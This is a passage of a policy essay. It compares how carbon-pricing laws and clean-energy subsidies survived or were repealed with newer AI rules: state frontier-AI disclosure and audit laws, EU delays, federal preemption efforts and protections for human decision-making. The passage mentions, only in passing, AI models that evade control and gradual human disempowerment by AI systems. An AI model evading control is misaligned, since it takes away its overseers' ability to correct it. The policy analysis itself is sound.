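Canada's industrial carbon price survived the 2025 repeal and was still in force that September, when Logg-Scarvell published her comparison. It charges large emitters according to their emissions per unit of output. Many large companies came to accept it, and some argued for keeping it because they wanted predictable rules. It also spares them much of the cost, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives complains that it exempts large portions of industrial emissions. The policy may have lasted partly because it was less demanding.

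After their defeat, Australian officials preserved a similar option by helping to prepare the Safeguard Mechanism, a limit on large emitters that the conservative government hardly used. When Labor returned to power in 2022, it strengthened the mechanism instead of trying to pass a new carbon price.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

American Democrats tried to avoid a backlash by offering subsidies instead of charging for pollution. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to firms and households that invested in clean energy, electric vehicles and the factories that make them. By one estimate, the credits were worth up to $730 billion over ten years. Democrats hoped the new jobs would lead Republican areas to defend the law. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that 85 per cent of the investment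 and 68 per cent of the jobs were due to go to districts that Republicans represented.

In a January 2025 University of Oxford policy brief, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) counted $421 billion of announced private investment that could qualify for the act's credits, about 78 per cent of it in Republican districts. To assess who might resist repeal, they scored each Republican representative on investment in the district, competitiveness of the seat and environmental voting record.

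Their final list had 32 representatives. Fourteen had signed a 2024 letter defending the credits, and the other 18 had high enough scores to be possible rebels. Since Republicans had a majority of three or fewer, a small rebellion could have defeated a bill. Mihan and Fankhauser expected a partial repeal and warned that party leaders might persuade even the letter's signatories to support a larger one.

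On 22 May, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that ended or phased out most of the credits. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* traced the votes of 14 Republicans who had jointly defended the credits the week before, some of whom were also on the Oxford list. Thirteen voted for the bill, and the other missed the vote but had intended to support it. Any one of the thirteen could have defeated the bill by voting against it. Buddy Carter of Georgia, for example, had seven projects with 4,462 jobs in his district.

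The Senate passed an amended version with the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, and the House approved it in July by 218 votes to 214. Two Republicans voted against it. One of them, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, was on the Oxford list, but he objected mainly to the Senate's changes to Medicaid. The Oxford brief had found no qualifying clean energy investment in his district.

Levin and colleagues expected the separation of powers to make American laws harder to reverse than Canadian ones, but it gave the Inflation Reduction Act little protection. Democrats had passed the law without Republican votes, using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Once Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, they could use the same procedure to cut the law back.

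### When local interests change votes

The rollback of the credits was also a small part of a bill that contained most of President Trump's domestic programme, so a Republican who wanted to save a battery factory had to be willing to block the president's tax cuts.

Local interests have had more influence when less was at stake for the party. In 2023, the House voted on whether to allow new tariffs on some imported solar panels. CSIS's analysis found that 12 of the 206 Democrats who voted, and 8 of the 217 Republicans, broke with their party. Each solar factory in a district more than doubled the likelihood that its representative would support the tariffs, and this largely explained which Democrats broke with their party. Companies developing solar farms generally wanted cheap imported panels, but the number of them in a district had no detectable effect.

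The tariff vote shows that a new industry can influence its representatives. But it was a single vote on a narrow question, and the industry was divided, so Republicans could take either side without appearing to endorse climate policy.

### Why the benefits did not win over voters

A law can also survive if grateful voters keep the politicians who passed it in office. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, tested whether this had begun to happen. They compared the locations of new projects with answers from more than 5,000 people in three national surveys in 2024.

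People who lived closer to a project were more likely to know about it, but no more likely to credit Joe Biden's administration. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, a Harvard article about the research, that 49 per cent of respondents thought their governor was at least partly responsible for the investments, compared with 41 per cent for Biden. Among Republicans, the figures were 46 per cent for governors and 31 per cent for Biden.

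The researchers also collected public statements about more than 300 projects. In an interview for Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian said that governors had made statements on two-thirds of the clean manufacturing projects, and Biden officials on about half. He described visiting a battery plant in Weirton, West Virginia, where a local politician jokingly credited Baby Dog, the governor's pet, who attended ribbon-cuttings. Governors often deserved some credit, because states had offered land and tax breaks to attract the factories.

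A second study, the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, by the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, compared counties that received clean manufacturing investment under Biden with similar counties that did not. It estimated the effect on the Democratic share of the 2024 presidential vote in nine ways, using three statistical models and three samples. All nine estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

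They also interviewed people around two battery plants backed by Ford. The company expected to create 1,700 jobs in Calhoun County, Michigan (one for every 78 residents), and 5,000 in Hardin County, Kentucky (one for every 22). Local leaders welcomed the jobs but mostly thought the plants would go ahead without federal help. Officials in the building trades unions understood the connection between federal policy and the plants much better, though one struggled to convince his members that Trump would reverse policies that helped them.

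Opponents of the Michigan plant had an organisational advantage because many of its future workers did not yet live nearby, whereas residents who feared pollution or disliked the look of the site could already vote. In August 2024, three challengers who campaigned against the plant won local primaries in Marshall, where Ford was building it. No comparable revolt occurred at the Kentucky site, where no local government had power over the project.

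Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing the law earlier would have helped, because the law probably did not determine when either project started. Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law passed. In December 2025 the company said it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers, so the benefits were also less secure than local leaders had believed.

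Some researchers have found political gains from climate investment. Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, found that investment had no general effect on the 2024 vote, but moved it 2 to 3 percentage points towards the Democrats in counties exposed to both foreign competition and the costs of cutting emissions. In Michigan, the gains faded with distance from the investment, but only in these counties. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, found that the party's vote improved slightly where projects went, but not enough to affect the result of the election.

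Pike's finding is plausible, since a new factory probably means more to a town that has already lost one. But it comes from a working paper, and researchers who examine enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance, even when the average effect is near zero. Pike had a theoretical reason for choosing these counties, which makes a chance finding less likely but does not rule it out.

### The credits that survived

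Congress kept some of the credits. The Roosevelt Institute's *Where America’s Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) reports that support will continue into the early 2030s for nuclear power, geothermal power, and factories that make clean energy equipment such as batteries. Credits for energy storage also survived. Buyers of electric vehicles lost theirs, and wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify.

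The amount of local investment does not explain this pattern, because Republican states have many wind and solar farms. Gazmararian thinks the surviving technologies had more bipartisan support. Trade groups also lobbied for particular credits, and car companies seem to have fought harder for the battery manufacturing credit than for the one that helped customers buy electric cars. Politicians could defend a battery factory as a way to compete with China, without mentioning the climate.

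Companies know which tax credits they receive and employ lobbyists to protect them, so they are better placed than voters to defend such a law. But their influence depends partly on voters, because a representative has less reason to defy party leaders to protect a local factory if nobody in the district will connect its closure with the vote.

The surviving credits preserve much of the industrial policy but less of the climate policy. A battery factory cuts emissions only if its batteries replace fossil fuels. A Princeton model projected that American emissions would be 40 to 44 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035 under Biden's policies, but only 25 per cent below after the changes. Two other models projected smaller differences, of about 9 and 4 percentage points.

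Companies cancelled $57 billion of planned clean energy investment in 2025, compared with $11 billion in 2023. They also announced $139 billion of new investment, so the industry did not collapse and may still lobby for new support. But the law did not protect its subsidies long enough to achieve its original target.

### When a policy weakens its own support

Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that researchers had focused on how policies strengthen their own support and neglected how policies weaken it, which was probably common. They later called this weakening self-undermining feedback and described three ways it can happen.

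When a policy imposes losses that organised groups did not expect, governments sometimes exempt those groups, as British Columbia did when it exempted greenhouse growers from the carbon tax in 2012. A policy can also add to the available alternatives, which makes it easier to replace. When Carney ended Canada's consumer carbon charge, he could promise to improve the industrial carbon price instead.

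Politicians can also exploit voters' dislike of losses. Suppose someone pays $300 a year in carbon tax, receives a $400 rebate, and feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. Repeal would save her $300 but take away $400, a loss that would feel as large as an $800 gain. If she understood this, she should defend the policy. But if she thought that less than $150 of the rebate depended on the tax, the loss would feel smaller than the gain, and she would support repeal.

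An opposition party can win over voters by talking about a carbon tax and ignoring its rebate. Safeguards for human influence could be vulnerable in the same way, because people would notice a slower decision more easily than a mistake an official prevented.

Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, distinguish policies that undermine themselves from those that never take hold. The Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits mostly belong in the second group, because few voters were grateful for them but there was no general backlash. Their popularity with companies may still have hurt them. Congress's tax analysts first expected the credits to cost about $80 billion over five years but later roughly quadrupled that estimate, so Republicans looking for money to pay for tax cuts could save more by ending them.

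### What the cases can prove

The table compares the main policies. "Recognised benefit" means that people knew they were gaining something and connected it with the policy.

| Policy | Visible cost | Recognised benefit | Organised defenders | Time in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's consumer tax | High | Low; many doubted that the money came back | Weak by 2025 | Almost 17 years | Repealed |
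| Australia's carbon price | High | Low | Officials, academics and some students | 2 years | Repealed |
| Canada's federal consumer charge | High | Mixed, despite direct rebates | Mostly officials and think tanks | 6 years | Ended |
| Canada's industrial price | Low for households | Some companies valued predictable rules | Some large companies | Since 2019 | In force in September 2025 |
| US wind and solar credits | Low | Low among voters | Developers and manufacturers | 3 years under the 2022 law; wind credits date from 1992 | Ending early |
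| US nuclear, storage and manufacturing credits | Low | Low among voters | Companies, with some support from both parties | 3 years before the 2025 law | Mostly kept |

The policies in the table that survived had not consistently been in force longer than the others. The two longest-lasting, the American wind credits and British Columbia's tax, both lost their political protection in 2025. A visible cost seems to make a consumer carbon price vulnerable, but Congress also cut wind and solar credits, which had no such cost. Organised companies helped some policies survive, but wind and solar developers were organised too, and their credits were still cut. The table omits party conflict, which may matter more than any factor it includes.

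These cases are enough to reject the claim that a government can protect a policy simply by spreading benefits among its opponents' voters. The Inflation Reduction Act offered benefits soon and imposed few direct costs. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), a preprint on the 2024 election, calls it a "most likely case" for winning electoral support. A failure where conditions seem favourable counts against the claim more than a failure elsewhere. Still, the election came only 27 months after the law passed, before many of the planned factories had opened.

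These cases cannot show how often policies designed to be hard to reverse fail. They attract attention largely because they ended in repeal, while other carbon policies have lasted. California has extended its carbon market to 2045, and Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991. The two Canadian repeals are also closer to one event than two, because British Columbia repealed its tax once the federal government had stopped requiring one.

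Canada's two carbon prices offer the best comparison. The same federal law created both, and they faced the same inflation and opposition party, but only the industrial price survived 2025. It was less visible to voters, less demanding and more acceptable to organised companies. With only one such pair, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

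## AI laws and company commitments as steps in a sequence

American states have begun to regulate AI developers in a way that resembles Canada's industrial carbon price. The rules apply to a few large companies, cost voters nothing they would notice, and mostly require things that the leading companies already did. California passed the first of these laws in September 2025. By July 2026, Illinois had gone further by requiring independent audits, which earlier California proposals had included but the final law left out. If California's law helped make the Illinois law possible, the two may be the first steps in a sequence of AI policies.

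The barriers that keep carbon prices low all have counterparts in AI. A strict safety standard could be expensive and still miss the danger, because researchers lack reliable tests for many things a model might do. The developers who would pay for it are rich and well organised, while the people it would protect are scattered. Few public agencies employ anyone who can examine a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). Each government also worries that AI companies will prefer places with looser rules.

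Disclosure might lower some of these barriers cheaply. Once companies publish their safety plans, officials can learn how the companies work, and outsiders can compare the companies' promises with their actions. Auditors could then supply expertise that the agencies lack. An American state also has less reason than a small country to fear losing companies, since a developer that moved its offices out of California would still want Californian customers.

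### From disclosure to audits

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

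A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but it does not specify how safe a model must be. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, such as the computing threshold. Only the legislature can act on the advice, so the yearly review prompts lawmakers to reconsider the law but does not automatically tighten it or stop them from weakening it.

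The bill became narrower as it moved through the legislature. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Anthropic, unions and AI safety groups supported the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed two business groups as opponents and three more, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, as opposed unless the legislature amended it.

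New York followed a similar course. Its RAISE Act included a yearly independent audit when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version of March 2026 largely copied California's definitions and dropped the audit. It also gave a new office in the state's financial regulator power to write rules, so New York may be able to tighten some requirements without another vote.

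Illinois restored the audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes it as having no equivalent in California or New York law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
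| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
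| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

### Did the first law lead to the next?

By Pahle and colleagues' test, these laws form a sequence only if California's helped to remove a barrier to the Illinois one.

Some of the evidence fits the idea of a sequence. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lists the topics a framework must cover in almost the same words as California's SB 53, so a company that had complied with SB 53 could reuse most of its work. The main new cost was a compulsory audit, which may have seemed a smaller change because SB 53 had already made developers report their use of outside evaluators. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move "from transparency to verification".

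The timing counts against a strong version of this story. SB 53 had been in force for less than five months when Illinois passed its bill in May 2026, which is too short for officials to learn much from the disclosures or for a new industry to grow up around them. Legislators in California and New York had also wanted audits before there were any disclosures to learn from. Greater public concern and more capable models could explain the Illinois vote equally well.

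It is more plausible that Illinois borrowed California's first step than that this step created new supporters. As with carbon pricing, borrowing can shorten a sequence, but it leaves Illinois with a requirement that few people yet have a stake in.

### Would auditors defend audits?

Auditors are the obvious candidates for that stake. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The two bills mainly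 organise the supply of auditors, and the Illinois law creates demand for them.

Very little would make the registry immediately hard to reverse, which is the first thing Levin and colleagues ask about. A registry needs an office and some staff, and a version of AB 1405 from early 2026 also gave it a dedicated fund. A later legislature could eliminate all of these without upsetting many people. Illinois's compulsory audits have a similar weakness, because nobody will earn money from them until 2028, and repeal before then would take away only expected income.

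Support could become entrenched once auditors had trained staff and signed contracts, but the market for auditing frontier developers is small. If ten developers each bought one audit a year, and each audit occupied 15 people for four months, there would be full-time work for only 50 people.

Expansion is where the idea looks most promising. If a legislature required audits of the AI used by 2,000 banks, hospitals and large employers, and each audit took three people one month, it would create another 500 full-time jobs. Auditors would then have a strong reason to ask for wider audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that the 2025 version of the bill set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law. A future law on lending software could therefore rely on the same auditing profession.

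But auditors may become dependent on the companies they examine. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at a Washington panel that Utah was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

For example, an auditor might have five clients that each pay $2 million a year. If it reports a serious failing at one of them, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing that client, an expected loss of $1 million a year. If it hides the failing and is caught, it loses its registration and all $10 million a year. Hiding the failing therefore makes financial sense if the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. An auditor with only one client would lose just $2 million a year with its registration, so hiding the failing makes financial sense if the chance is below 50 per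 cent.

Frontier auditing will have few clients, so an auditor may soften a report to keep one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer or to accept pay that depends on the result. These rules prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor could still fear losing next year's contract. If the state chose the auditor and charged the developer a fee, the auditor would not lose work by reporting honestly.

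Financial auditing shows how both things can happen. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. After Enron's collapse exposed years of misleading accounts, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and required large companies to pay for audits of their financial controls. The auditing profession's failure led to a reform that gave the surviving accounting firms a great deal of work.

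More audits would not necessarily make AI safer. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own framework can pass a company that promised very little. Auditors gain from more audits, but not obviously from stricter standards. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same panel that legislators must first define what an audit measures. His organisation has opposed several state AI laws, but he is right about this, because without that definition the profession could entrench a procedure that reveals nothing important.

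### Steps that went backwards

The European Union was postponing some of its most important AI rules while Illinois was adding audits. The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee and override them, and organisations that use them must give that job to someone with suitable training and authority.

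Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law, the omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that summer. Their case was reasonable. Without a delay, a firm that sells recruitment software would have to guess what adequate human oversight means and might pay to redesign its product twice, which would be hardest for small firms.

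Delay can also weaken political support for the rules. A company that prepared for August 2026 has paid for compliance before its rivals, and it might have defended the rules once they applied to everyone. After a postponement, it has a reason to wait next time. The omnibus loosened the law on slow harms but tightened it where the victims were easy to picture, by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

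Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 AI Act regulated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on telling people when a system has been involved in a decision about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

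Company promises proved even easier to change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is the reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma.

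Nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the old pledge, and no group lost money when it ended. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which critics can at least check. Anthropic delayed training its next model later that year, so a company that drops a promise to pause may still pause.

SB 53 only partly solves the problem of companies changing their promises. A large developer that weakens its legally required framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Until it does, the state can penalise the developer for breaking the old framework. The developer can still promise less, and the threat of a penalty might even encourage it to do so.

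### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could also undo the state laws. A federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

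The administration followed this in March 2026 with a proposal for Congress. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, warned that "50 different state regulatory regimes" could stifle innovation and make the country lose its lead in AI, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Schruers adds that small businesses find conflicting laws especially expensive. His association estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

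The argument about conflicting laws is somewhat persuasive for the 131 state AI bills that CCIA says became law in 2025, but much less so for the laws on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have adopted such similar frontier rules that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, and small companies are exempt from the heaviest duties.

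The White House also intervened against a Republican bill in Utah. Fiefia's bill called for published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2026 the administration told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

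In Congress, a June 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In return, large developers would have faced audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that both the audits and the freeze on state rules would expire after that period unless Congress renewed them. The audits would have been more frequent than those in Illinois, but their supporters would have had to win a second vote to keep them. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI", and a group of 203 state legislators opposed the freeze.

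The two representatives then put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, for example, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline.

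A federal minimum would work as a ratchet, much as California's stricter car standards did, while a federal maximum would stop states from taking the next step. By early December, Obernolte had not accepted the change (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Congress had passed neither version.

Each new state law may make a federal maximum harder to pass. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," said Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Supporters of a single national rule expect the state laws to become harder to reverse, as designed path dependence would predict.

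### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of this dispute spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited money if they operate independently of candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First wanted stricter rules and got some of its funding from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in seeing its rivals regulated too.

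Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners may not support its agenda. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

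In the clearest contest, a Democratic primary in New York in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but employees at OpenAI objected so strongly to the campaign that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. OpenAI still needs its employees' work, and their objections influenced Brockman more than the rival super PAC did.

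In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes the results as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors, though a national swing to the Democrats probably mattered more in most races. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do more harm than good to society, so politicians now have a reason to avoid looking close to the industry. But many of those voters were worried about data centres and may not have heard of frontier frameworks.

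A strict federal AI law will be difficult to pass, because from January Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump can veto what Congress sends him. A federal ban on state AI laws will also be difficult, because it would need support from a Democratic House. The separation of powers, which failed to protect the Inflation Reduction Act, is for now protecting the state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original act, will be in the House to argue for them.

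### Which rules have gained defenders

Disclosure has the broadest support. Anthropic and AI safety groups backed it from the start, and legislators from both parties have voted for it. Audits have gained political support quickly. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates favoured disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But most of this support is about a year old, and no auditors yet depend on the Illinois law for their income. Support could grow after a serious accident, or fall if there is a recession or the industry changes its position.

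Almost all of these rules concern dangerous capabilities. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident, so if a tax office replaced every assessor with an obedient model, the supplier would have nothing to report.

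The revised FRONTIER Act proposed by Trahan would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The disclosures and audits would show how much influence people keep over AI development, but not how much they keep over hospitals or courts.

The European high-risk duties and Colorado's original act bore more directly on human influence, since they concerned decisions about people's jobs, loans and benefits. Europe postponed its duties, and Colorado replaced its act. Such rules affect thousands of employers, banks and public agencies, and the people the rules protect seldom know that a system has treated them badly. Frontier laws affect only a handful of developers, some of whom want them. Two cases do not establish a general rule, but this difference could help explain why audits of AI developers advanced in the same year that safeguards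 for ordinary decisions were set back.

Federal policy could widen that gap. Under the White House proposal, states should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Courts might apply that principle to laws that reserve decisions for people, such as California's limit on firing workers by AI alone. The FRONTIER Act is more cautious and would leave states free to regulate organisations that use AI. If Congress passed it in that form, Illinois could still require a benefits office to keep human caseworkers, even if its audits of developers were blocked.

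## Could designed path dependence keep human influence in place?

A law requiring a benefits office to keep human caseworkers would protect human influence only if later governments did not repeal or weaken it and the caseworkers really made decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene to prevent gradual disempowerment, but they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

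Kulveit and colleagues suggest four kinds of response. Researchers could measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking what share of large companies' decisions AI systems make. Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue or restricting what AI systems can own. People could gain new ways to exert influence, such as faster democratic procedures, or AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with other AI systems. Finally, researchers could work out how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. Kulveit and colleagues call this system-wide alignment, and nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

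Measurement has begun on a small scale. From January 2027, when automation is wholly or substantially the cause of a mass layoff, Californian employers must also state how many people will lose their jobs and which tasks they are automating, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The state will publish summaries. But an employer that stopped hiring and let its staff retire would have nothing to report, so the figures will probably miss much of the gradual change.

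Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. Countries that limited AI might also fall behind countries that did not, until the most powerful economies were those where citizens had the least say. Designed path dependence might make a stopgap last longer at home, but it would help against foreign competition only if the policy spread abroad.

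Levin and colleagues ask three questions: what makes a policy immediately hard to reverse, what entrenches support for it, and what expands that support. Four kinds of measure seem worth testing against these questions: rights to a human decision, public funds that pay citizens, taxes that keep a government dependent on its citizens, and human skill in public administration.

### A right to a human decision

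On 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, using evidence such as the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. The employee must also receive written notice that software was the main basis for the decision.

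The law is a small step that passed after a larger one failed. Newsom vetoed a bill with the same nickname in October 2025 because he thought its restrictions "overly broad", according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against it, and that it passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17. The narrower bill passed by 53 to 14, after legislators had narrowed it further. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier drafts let workers sue for damages and covered "deactivation", as when a delivery app shuts out a driver.

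Very little makes SB 947 immediately hard to reverse. Nobody has built anything or taken a job because of it, and the people it will protect do not yet know that it will protect them. Someone who keeps a job because a manager questioned the software may be grateful, but such people will be few and scattered.

Unions are more promising defenders. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the law, and the law gives unions something to bargain with because an employer can avoid its requirements through a collective agreement that explicitly waives them and protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also exempts systems that employers need to meet certain federal requirements on aircraft, defence and space, but most companies would have to negotiate with a union to get an exemption. However, a union might accept weak protection in return for higher pay.

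Support could also expand. SB 947 lets cities and counties adopt equal or stronger protections, and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that a few other states are working on similar laws. Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Doctors and nurses have professional associations and a lasting interest in such a rule, so they are better defenders of it than people who have just lost their jobs.

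Employers might still treat the review as a formality. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily relies", and the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. Suppose a company disciplines 1,000 workers a year on its software's advice, and a careful review of each case costs $40 of a manager's time. Skipping the reviews would save $40,000, which is more than the company would owe in civil penalties unless the state penalised at least 8 per cent of the violations. But evasion is riskier than the penalty alone suggests. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, and once someone shows that an employer used software for such a decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it complied with the law.

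### Do human overseers really decide?

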